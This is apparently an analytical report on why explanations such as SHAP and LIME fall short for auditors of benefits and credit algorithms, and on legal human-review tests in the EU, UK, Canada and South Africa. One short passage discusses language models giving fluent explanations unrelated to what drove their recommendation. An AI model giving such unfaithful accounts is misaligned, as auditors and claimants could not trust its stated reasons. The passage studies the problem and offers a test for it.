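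Rotterdam used a model to choose welfare recipients for re-examination. Its selections led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019, and the city retired the model in 2021. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports later published its code, model file and training data, and showed that it performed poorly and selected people from vulnerable groups more often than expected. But those files cannot show how investigators treated the selected residents, or how often they dropped mistaken cases. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that several major hazards would have remained even if the model had been easy to interpret. The city's own auditors had found that nobody had clear responsibility for the system as a whole.

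Avola's register entry has the same gap, although its rules come from published law and are far easier to follow than Rotterdam's model. Here too, someone would have to independently reassess a random sample of cases to judge the caseworkers' review. The benefits agency had the staff and files to attempt something similar with its 2,400 cases, but it told the staff to record what reviewers had done without judging it.

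## Why explanations often fail auditors and compliance staff

Investigators had to use incomplete records to piece together how the Dutch benefits model worked. Many newer systems explain each result, but an explanation can be accurate and still not show auditors what went wrong, as with the outdated register entry in the Avola example.

### A fraud score of 0.60

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model that gives each claimant a fraud score from 0 to 1, and an investigator reviews every case that reaches a threshold of 0.50. One claimant scores 0.60. The agency explains the score with feature attribution, which divides the score among the model's inputs.

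| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---:|
| Base | 0.20 |
| Income mismatch | +0.25 |
| Address changes | +0.10 |
| Other factors | +0.05 |
| Total | 0.60 |

The base is the average score in a reference group, in this case all claimants. The other rows show how this claimant's data moved her score away from that average. A widely used method called SHAP calculates these contributions with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the claimant's facts one at a time, measures how far each one moves the score, and averages the results over every possible order. If *b* is the base and *φ* is the contribution of each input, then:

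score = *b* + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₙ

The parts always add up to the score, so the table looks complete, but they also depend on the reference group. If the agency compared the claimant with people already under investigation, whose average score might be 0.45, the contributions would add up to 0.15 instead of 0.40, even though neither she nor the model had changed.

The table tells an auditor that the income mismatch mattered most. It leaves several questions open:

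- Is the income record right? An employer may have reported the same payment twice.
- Are the rule and the threshold lawful? If the agency averaged annual pay as Robodebt did, the table would still read "income mismatch".
- Which version of the software ran? The agency may have produced the explanation later, with an updated model.
- How often are such cases wrong? A score of 0.60 does not mean a 60% chance of fraud unless somebody has checked what happened in similar cases.
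- Did the investigator read the file, or only the table?

A more precise attribution would not answer any of them.

### A reason and a legal reason

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues tested in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) whether legal experts could use such explanations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. The experts took the role of legal adviser to a bank whose software had refused two loan applicants, one rightly classed as high-risk and the other wrongly.

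Every expert saw a chart of the inputs that mattered most across all customers. Each also saw two of three kinds of explanation for the individual applicant: a SHAP chart, a pair of altered applications that the software would have accepted, or a pair of rules, one leading to refusal and one to approval. Most experts found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand. They thought the SHAP charts and altered applications were inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair, and disagreed about the rules. A small majority thought the altered applications would help a customer contest a refusal. One expert pointed out that they let customers check whether the bank had entered their data correctly.

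The experts' answers about the quality of the explanations did not differ noticeably between correct and incorrect refusals. The questions did not test whether the experts could spot mistakes, but the result fits how attribution methods work. An attribution describes the model's calculation, which can look the same for a good customer whom the model misjudges as for a bad customer.

This evidence comes from a very small sample in banking, and only four of the experts assessed the rules. The explanations were also meant for customers, so an audit team with its own statistician might learn more from them. Still, if specialists in data-protection law could not use the charts to check lawfulness, a benefits agency's compliance officer would probably struggle too.

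Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that this difficulty would remain even if the charts were easier to read. He distinguishes how a decision-maker reaches a result from the reasons that justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but isn't expected to describe which neurons fired during the hearing. Górski wants the same kind of justification from a lender that uses a credit score. He thinks that listing the model's weights creates a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender formally complies but the customer learns nothing useful.

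In the fraud example, a justification would include the claimant's earnings in a given month, the amount she reported, the provision that required her to report her earnings, and the evidence that she knew. The contribution of +0.25 contains none of this. Michigan's software could not determine intent, and no attribution of its output could have supplied the missing evidence.

Górski's article is a legal argument about consumer credit, supported by earlier studies and his own experience of building such systems, so it does not measure how well justifications work. Justifications can also leave out what influenced a decision. As Górski acknowledges in his comparison with judges, a judge's bias or intuition can influence a ruling without appearing in the written reasons. The Dutch benefits agency could have given a lawful reason for cutting someone's benefit, such as a missing document, while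 its model selected people for review partly by nationality. An auditor who read only the justifications would have missed the discrimination, but an analysis of the model's inputs could have revealed it. Auditors therefore need both the justifications and an analysis of the model.

### Who writes explanations and who reads them

Agencies usually leave it to developers to design explanations. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, studied how well developers do this and whether a written policy improves their explanations. They gave 194 graduate students a model that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The students had to explain both the device in general and individual results. Most had experience in data science or software engineering, and all had taken lectures and a lab session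 on explanation techniques. The researchers designed the task to take about eight hours.

In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy on explanations. Some versions were a single sentence and others a detailed list of requirements. They also gave different purposes for the policy, or none. These differences had almost no effect. In the second experiment, all 70 students received the detailed policy and were graded in their course on whether they followed it. The researchers also told them to write the general explanation for nurses and the individual one for patients.

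Grading made students comply with more of the requirements but did little to make the explanations easier to understand. The researchers judged that 88% of the individual explanations in the first experiment required knowledge of machine learning, and 86% in the second. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels in the image as a list of numbers. Even with grading, only 20% stated which personal data the device had used, and fewer than half explained how to report misuse or harm. Grading did lead more students to describe how the device fitted into patients' care, especially in the explanations for nurses.

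Students in the first experiment also assessed their own compliance, and many claimed to have met requirements that they plainly had not. Compliance staff often rely on such self-assessments. If an agency asks its supplier to confirm that explanations are "clear and accessible", the supplier may sincerely say yes even when no caseworker can use them.

The study concerns a medical device, and the researchers themselves rated the explanations, without testing them on nurses or patients. Most students also had no access to medical experts. Developers who could sit beside caseworkers for a week might do better, but the policy alone did not lead these students to write for the people who would read their explanations.

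*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) examines the problem from the readers' side, using interviews with 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, held between April and November 2025. Participants ranked accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed by importance and explained their rankings. They generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions every system had to meet. Ease of understanding determined whether staff would use the system and could defend its results.

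One participant showed SHAP charts to a bank's business team, who could not follow them because they were used to the coefficients of older statistical models. The participant had to sort each input's effect into simple categories and describe it in words. Another, who certifies AI systems, requires a more detailed audit trail for riskier uses. A customer might learn only that the account balance was too low, but someone tracing the decision backwards needs more technical detail at each step.

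In a benefits agency, the claimant, the investigator and the auditor have different questions about the 0.60 score, and one explanation is unlikely to answer them all. A compliance officer may need the legal basis for using address changes, while a technical auditor may need the code that counts them. An agency that writes a single explanation will probably write it for whoever has to approve the system. One finance professional said explainability was "for the regulator mostly".

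Nearly all of this evidence comes from outside government, and the finance sample is skewed towards Europe and the researchers' own network. Evite and colleagues used the rankings to prompt discussion and deliberately did not analyse them statistically. The interviews show what practitioners find difficult, but not how often explanations mislead auditors.

### Explanations that do not match the model

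The explanations discussed so far accurately describe what the model did, and researchers call such explanations faithful. An explanation can also be clear and plausible but wrong about what produced the result.

Even accurate explanation methods can disagree about a single decision. Suppose the fraud model reacts more strongly when an income mismatch and address changes occur together. With neither, the claimant would score 0.25, which is the base plus the other factors. With only the income mismatch she would score 0.45, with only the address changes 0.30, and with both 0.60. The Shapley method averages each factor's effect when it is added first and when it is added second. The income mismatch adds 0.20 when added first and 0.30 when added second, for an average of 0.25. The address changes add 0.05 or 0.15, for an average of 0.10. The agency's table shows these averages, but other reasonable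 methods give different figures.

| Method | Income mismatch | Address changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Remove one factor from the full case | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Add one factor to a case with neither | 0.20 | 0.05 |

All three rows are correct calculations from the same model. Without the address changes, the model would have given the claimant 0.45, and no investigator would have seen her case. That would matter a great deal to her appeal if she had moved repeatedly to escape a violent partner. But someone who subtracts 0.10 from 0.60 would wrongly conclude that she would have reached the threshold anyway. An agency that wanted to play down its use of address changes could choose the last row and report a contribution of only 0.05.

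In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and Aydin similarly warn internal auditors that some methods oversimplify complex models or give inconsistent interpretations, and that some assume the inputs are independent and so leave out interactions like the one above. Another common method, LIME, randomly makes slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a simpler model to the results. Because the copies are random, two runs can explain the same decision differently. An auditor should therefore ask which method an agency used, which reference group it chose and whether rerunning the method gives the same explanation.

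Language models add a different risk. Some financial institutions now use them to turn SHAP values into sentences, and a benefits agency could do the same with the fraud table. An auditor can check those sentences against the numbers. But if a language model recommends an outcome and then generates an explanation, the auditor may have no numbers to check it against. The explanation can be fluent and fit the case even if something else in the file led to the recommendation.

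One of the finance professionals warned that a language model's explanation may have little to do with the actual input, and stressed that people must constantly check it by hand. Evite and colleagues describe the problem as pervasive, but the paper they cite for this dates from 2020, before today's language models, so their study doesn't show how often current models' stated reasons are unfaithful. The rate probably varies by model and task, and an agency should measure the rate on its own cases before it sends such reasons to claimants.

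One way to test a model's explanation is to change the fact it cites and run the case again. If the explanation for recommending an investigation is an income mismatch, staff can correct the income, leave everything else alone and see whether the recommendation changes. A single unchanged result does not prove the explanation false, because other facts in the case, such as address changes, might have been enough on their own. But if the explanations cite income across hundreds of cases and correcting it rarely changes the recommendation, nobody should rely on them.

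### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, found that she was not creditworthy. But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good. Dun & Bradstreet also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

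An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not meet the GDPR's requirement to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company provided nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough. The woman sued, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to disclose.

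The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that people subject to such automated decisions have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must enable them to contest the decision. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. In the fraud example, the agency could tell the claimant that she would have scored 0.45 without the address changes and 0.30 without the income mismatch. She could understand and use that without knowing what a Shapley value is.

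The word "actually" rules out a general description that does not match what the company did. But a short explanation in plain language does not let its reader check whether it is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had listed what the woman would need to check one: the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could compare them.

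The CJEU did not make that list the standard for what every person must receive. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The case concerns a private company, but the GDPR also covers public bodies, and the ruling suggests a sensible division for them too. The claimant gets a short account she can act on, and an authority with the power to inspect gets the material needed to verify it. A benefits agency that kept only the short account could not give the authority that material.

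### What explanations are good for

Reviewers do not seem to find many more errors when they have an explanation. The experiments described earlier found no clear improvement, although none of them tested benefits investigators.

An explanation is most likely to expose an error when the reader already knows something that contradicts it. If the fraud table showed the income figure itself, the claimant would notice at once that her employer had reported a payment twice, but the investigator would have no reason to doubt the figure without calling the employer. An explanation should therefore show the values the software used and their sources, and it should reach the person who can recognise a mistake in them.

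Explanations are also useful before a system goes live. Górski accepts that engineers can use them to look for bugs and bias. Developers of the fraud model might discover that it treats a new spelling of a street name as a change of address. They could fix that error once, rather than rely on investigators to notice it in thousands of separate files.

An explanation can lead auditors to the right question even when it doesn't contain the answer. Damen and colleagues, who work for the consulting firm Protiviti, trained a model to predict loan defaults and used LIME to explain one of its results. The main factors counting against the applicant were a low checking-account balance and young age. An auditor who saw this should ask whether the bank may lawfully count youth against an applicant, and whether the model needs age at all. The LIME explanation doesn't answer these questions, but without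 it the auditor might not have known to ask them.

The same example shows why auditors need a model's error rate as well as an explanation. LIME reported the model's own estimate of an 82% probability that the loan was bad. The model was wrong about 52 of the 200 loans in the researchers' test, and LIME could have produced an equally tidy chart for any of them. Damen and colleagues therefore advise auditors to read explanations together with the model's accuracy and stability. They expect explanations to help internal auditors, but they demonstrate the techniques without testing whether auditors who use them find more faults.

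Explanations can also help with appeals. One legal expert in the GDPR study thought customers could contest a decision even if they did not fully understand the SHAP chart, because they would know where to inquire further. A claimant who knows that the income mismatch added most to her score can send payslips instead of guessing what the agency suspects. But explanations used this way help only people who appeal, and those people must find the agency's mistakes themselves.

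### An audit trail for the claimant's case

To answer the questions that the 0.60 score leaves open, the agency needs records from the people and systems around the model.

| Open question | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the income record right? | The figure used, with its source and date; the employer's original report; the claimant's reply and payslips |
| Are the rule and the threshold lawful? | The legal provision behind each rule; final legal advice; who approved the threshold of 0.50, when and why |
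| Which version ran? | Version numbers for the model, rules, threshold and explanation method; an archived copy that reproduces the score |
| How often are such cases wrong? | Fresh investigations of a random sample of cases with similar scores |
| Did the investigator read the file? | Who opened which documents and when; any enquiries made; the investigator's decision and reasons |

The agency has to save the income figure it had on the day of the decision. If the employer later corrects its report and the database overwrites the old entry, an auditor who reruns the case will get a lower score and may never learn why the claimant came under suspicion. The saved figure shows only what the software used, so the auditor also needs the payslips or the employer's answer to judge whether that figure was correct.

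The legal records have to cover changes in the law as well as the original approval. Australia's job-seeker system kept cancelling payments automatically after the law changed from saying that payments "must" be cancelled to saying that they "may" be. An explanation of any one cancellation would have correctly described the rule the system applied, even though that rule was out of date. For the fraud score, the file should also show what managers knew when they chose the 0.50 threshold, such as how many more innocent people they expected to investigate at 0.50 than at 0.60.

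Caputo (2026) proposes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system used in an administrative action, documenting its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. He also proposes a test for when an update changes a system so much that it amounts to amending the rule the system applies, which would require the agency to go through a new legal process. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", so the paperwork would be considerable, but an agency could reuse much of it across many decisions. An auditor could learn from the dossier what version 4.2 of the fraud model was and how well it had performed, but the claimant's own file would still have to record that version 4.2 produced her score.

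The auditor could try to reproduce the 0.60 with that version and the saved inputs. Reproducing it would show only that the software followed its formula, as with the published information on Australia's aged-care algorithm.

Estimating the error rate takes the most work, because somebody has to establish the truth in a sample of cases. Suppose independent staff reinvestigate 200 randomly chosen claimants with scores between 0.55 and 0.65 and find no fraud in 60. The estimated error rate is 30%, and sampling error alone puts the likely range at roughly 24% to 36%. If they reinvestigate only 20 and find no fraud in six, the estimate is still 30%, but the range is about 15% to 50%, which is too wide to guide a decision about the threshold. The sample should include cases that the original investigators dropped. Michigan's review left out such cases.

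The agency would also have to repeat the exercise, because claimants, employers and software all change. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that auditors should monitor systems throughout their use and treat each result as an estimate with a margin of uncertainty. The paper is a proposal about AI systems in general, and it acknowledges that the right answers may arrive late or not at all. It also notes that outside researchers can often only submit inputs and observe outputs, while an organisation's own staff can inspect everything. A researcher with that limited access could discover that address changes raise the fraud score, but not that an employer had reported this claimant's pay twice.

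A log can show that the investigator opened the payslips at 10:14 and decided at 10:31, or that she decided without opening them, but it can't fully prove that she read the file. It also has to separate her actions from the software's, which Michigan's log did not do reliably. Her written reasons are better evidence that she read the file if they mention something that appears only in the documents, such as the duplicated payment, than if they repeat "income mismatch" from the explanation.

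## Laws that require human review and the tests for whether it counts

Whether an investigator read the file can also determine which legal protections a claimant gets. In the EU and the UK, the strictest data-protection rules on automated decisions apply only when no person plays a meaningful part. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, describes two legal roles for human review: it helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and data-protection law may require agencies to provide it. The first role gives agencies a reason to appoint a reviewer even if that reviewer corrects very little.

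### Article 22 and the token reviewer

A French law of 1978 barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. The EU adopted a more general version in 1995 and later carried it into Article 22 of the GDPR. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), Article 22 applies if there is a decision about a person, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a social benefit, for example, has a legal effect.

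European data-protection authorities agreed in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, so Article 22 of the GDPR still applies when an official approves every score. In their guidelines, they also expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

This test is easy to apply to an investigator who approves 1,000 flags without opening a file, but much harder to apply to one who spends two minutes on each file and dismisses 30 of the flags. The guidelines set no minimum review time or override rate. A minimum override rate would be a poor test, because someone reviewing accurate software should rarely override it.

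Article 22 allows fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them. Governments can therefore legislate for full automation. For contracts and consent, Article 22 itself guarantees the right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it leaves the safeguards to that law, so a benefits claimant's protection may depend heavily on the country.

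According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority that had investigated the Dutch benefits model fined Uber for breaking the rule, after 171 French drivers complained. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and closed some permanently. The fine also covers a failure to inform drivers properly. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. The authority found that the decisions were fully automated, so the case offers little guidance on agencies where an employee clicks "approve" on the software's decisions.

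### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled, in case C-634/21, that SCHUFA's score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have had to ask the lender about a calculation it had no access to, and SCHUFA, which did have access, would have owed her no explanation. The right to an explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case depends on the same rule.

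If a city buys fraud scores from a company and the city's investigators stop benefits in nearly every case above 0.50, the company's score could be a decision under Article 22, even though a city employee signs every letter. But the CJEU did not set a percentage for "strongly". If the investigators dropped half of the flags after making their own enquiries, the company would have a good argument that its score was only a starting point.

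The SCHUFA ruling is harder to apply when one agency both calculates the score and decides the case. Reviewers at the Dutch benefits agency never saw the risk model's scores, so they could not use them when they cut a benefit. But the scores had already determined which applicants would wait, sometimes for months, for their first payment. If such a wait is a "similarly significant" effect, selecting someone for review could itself have been an automated decision, though SCHUFA only makes that easier to argue and does not settle it.

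### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on software based on its use, so an agency cannot avoid them simply by adding a caseworker. Its high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. A supplier can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision, but not if the system profiles people. A system that gives each claimant a fraud score would therefore remain high-risk.

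The Act might not cover Avola. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and Avola applies coded conditions from welfare law. Robodebt's averaging formula would probably have fallen outside the Act for the same reason.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally;
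- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a watchlist, the Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work. The Act has no equivalent rule for benefits, so one person can review an accusation of fraud.

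In *Better Together?*, a legal analysis that shares its title with the child-welfare experiment described earlier, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi find that the Act only partly supports the fairness that human oversight is meant to provide. They criticise the way the Act divides duties between suppliers and users, and its lack of rules on how organisations should run oversight or how long oversight should last. They also warn that explanations and transparency can make overseers rely too much on the system.

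The supplier must make it possible for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, and the agency must appoint suitable people, but neither article requires anyone to measure whether those people reject wrong recommendations. Awareness may not be enough, since the professionals whom the Joint Research Centre warned about a discriminatory AI followed it as often as the fair one. A supplier might try to meet its duty with an on-screen warning. An agency could make that warning useless by allowing four minutes per file, unless a court or regulator decides that the "support" in Article 26 includes enough time.

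### High-risk duties that start in 2027

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to benefits software. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Date | High-risk systems covered |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Systems in listed uses, including decisions on public benefits |
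| 2 August 2028 | Systems built into regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems for public authorities that were already in use when the rules began |

The first two dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The third comes from a version of *Article 111, EU AI Act* that predates the amendments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reflects the amendments and still shows a milestone in August 2030. An agency that launches a benefits model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore have almost three years before it has to comply.

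The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), says that delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law also weakened a general training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to help them develop that understanding. For overseers of high-risk systems, the stricter competence requirement in Article 26 will matter more than this general duty.

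Under one amendment, organisations that use high-risk AI may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency could use such data to test whether a fraud model flags ethnic minorities more often and whether its reviewers are less likely to dismiss those flags.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK has moved from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", in the words of Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision is significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

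Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data. To automate disability claims, a benefits agency would normally need either explicit consent or both a legal basis for the decision and a substantial public interest.

The Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision may therefore fall outside that definition if an analyst could have intervened but never looked at it. The ordinary test requires involvement, not just an opportunity for it, so a benefits official who never looked at a decision would not meet it.

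The UK's data-protection regulator has published draft guidance on the ordinary test. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) expects the reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can change the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
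- take account of the relevant data and factors.

Reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unreviewed. Designing the software or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved.

Applying the draft criteria to the Dutch, American and Australian systems described earlier shows what the criteria can distinguish, although UK law does not govern those systems.

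| Reviewers | What they could do | Would it probably count? |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County's screeners and supervisors | Read the file and override the score | Yes |
| Dutch benefits reviewers | Decide the case without seeing the score | Yes |
| Michigan staff handling unanswered questionnaires | Apply the same decision rules as the software | Doubtful |
| Australian officers handling job seekers' penalties | Judge the excuse, but not decline to cancel the benefit | Not for the cancellation |
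| Australian aged-care assessors | Enter answers, but not change the funding level | No |

The criteria identify the two Australian groups who lacked the power to change the result. They are much less useful for judging how well reviewers decide. The Dutch reviewers, for example, had full authority over their cases but often stopped childcare benefit without sending the reminder the law required.

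The ICO's draft may also leave out simple rule-based software, because under it software makes a decision only if it assesses someone's data in some way. Carrying out a rule that people fixed beforehand may not count. The guidance gives the example of a shop's payment system that rejects certain types of card. It is unclear how complex the rules can be before the software starts to assess people. A benefits agency could argue that a rule such as "cancel the payment after three failures without an excuse" was a decision its managers had made in advance. That would be a bad result, since a wrong rule of this kind led to the unlawful cancellations in Australia.

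In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Agencies have therefore had to apply the new test for most of a year with only draft guidance.

### The duty to inquire

English public law also requires officials to know enough to make a decision. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that courts should apply this older rule to decisions that people make on AI advice. Article 22C does not cover those decisions if the human involvement is meaningful.

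The rule comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools, but a newly elected council decided to keep them. The new council had little time to select pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought it was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had addressed the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not informed himself adequately because he had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

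Later cases limited the duty. In a challenge over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court said that what inquiries to make is mainly up to the authority. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible. The missing information must be so important that deciding without it was irrational. In *Balajigari*, a 2019 immigration case, the Court of Appeal added that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

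Huq argues that when an AI recommendation strongly influences a decision, the authority should examine whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. The extent of the inquiry required would depend on the law the authority is applying and how heavily it relies on the system. For the claimant with the fraud score of 0.60, an investigator would need evidence about her income, and the agency would also need to know how often claimants with similar scores turn out to be innocent.

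This division of work is sensible because the duty falls on the public authority. A caseworker cannot test a model while handling cases, but managers can commission the testing once, repeat it when the software changes and tell staff the results. In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns that a council may be in difficulty if it cannot explain the source or quality of an AI system's main inputs.

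Scholars disagree about how strictly courts should apply the duty. Paul Craig, an administrative law scholar, doubts that the ordinary rationality test is demanding enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing test can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes. There is some sign that the test is flexible outside AI. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case suggesting that the home secretary has a more demanding duty of inquiry in some immigration detention decisions.

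Huq's approach would apply to an authority that had never asked about error rates. Craig's concern seems stronger for an authority that had asked and received a superficial answer. For example, a court applying the ordinary test might have accepted the Australian employment department's tests of its job-seeker software as a reasonable inquiry, although the department could not show that those tests covered the Act itself.

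### Universal Credit and the final human decision

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions relies on human reviewers in Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. It has used a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances, which are loans for people who cannot wait about five weeks for their first payment. Staff check the flagged requests and make any decision to refuse one.

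In February 2024 the department analysed whether the model treated different groups fairly, and later released the analysis under freedom-of-information law. The department found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but had not tested for disparities by race, sex or religion. It nevertheless saw no immediate concern about unfair treatment, partly because a person always makes the final decision.

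That reasoning overlooks the harm delay can cause. If the model wrongly flags disabled people more often, a careful official may clear them all, but they will still have waited longer for money they needed quickly. Under the ICO's draft, a decision is any outcome of an analysis that may influence what happens next, which could include a referral for checks. Whether the referral is also "significant" would depend on the length of the delay. A few hours probably wouldn't matter much, but two weeks without money for food could.

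To rely on its staff's final decisions as a safeguard, the department would also have to know how many wrong flags staff dismiss, and whether they do so equally often for each group. A claimant could argue under the duty to inquire that the department needed this information, and the missing analysis by race and sex, before using the model. The claimant would have to persuade a court that going ahead without them was irrational, which is hard to do when the department had already done some testing.

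### Canada: more impact, more people

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to most federal departments and covers both software that helps officials decide and software that replaces them. Before using a system, a department answers a long questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The resulting score puts the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Likely effect on people | Who may make the final decision | Peer review |
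|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Software or a person | None |
| II | Moderate, usually short-term | Software or a person | At least one expert |
| III | High, hard to reverse | A person | At least one expert |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | A person | At least two experts |

Peer review here means that qualified outsiders, such as academics or specialists from another government body, examine the system rather than individual cases, so it is managerial oversight. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary. A good expert could have found Michigan's averaging fault, which investigators could not correct.

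The level depends on the department's own answers to a questionnaire, which scores the system's likely impact as a percentage. Level III starts just above 50%. If the department also scores at least 80% for precautions, such as consultation and checks on data quality, it can deduct 15% from the impact score. A system with an impact score of 55% would then drop to about 47% and Level II, which does not require a person to make the final decision. Good precautions may reduce the risk, but consulting more people does not make a wrongful refusal easier to reverse.

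At Levels III and IV, the requirement for a human decision has the same weakness as the European tests. A department can name the official who makes the final decision without showing that the official finds errors. The directive at least requires departments to test and monitor the system whether or not a person signs the result. But it is a government policy, not an Act of Parliament, and does not bind the provinces, which run most social assistance.

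### South Africa: a rule that no reviewer could repair

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 (about US$23) a month, in May 2020. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes how new regulations in April 2022 required people to apply online and often made the result of a software check definitive. The software looked for income in applicants' bank accounts and government databases. People could appeal, but only online.

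Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her brother to buy medicine for their mother. The income limit for the grant was R624 a month, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026). The software could treat the deposit as income and refuse her the grant, even though she spent the money on her mother. A loan from a neighbour could have the same effect.

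The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. On 23 January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria declared several of them unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that online-only applications affected the rights to equality and social security, and that automation had unfairly excluded people who qualified.

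The court did not need to decide how much human involvement is enough, because it struck down the rules that the software applied. This was a better remedy than ordering staff to confirm each result, because a clerk who checked that R700 had reached the woman's account and then applied the same definition of income would also have refused her. To help her, the clerk would have needed the power to ask what the money was for and to not count it as income.

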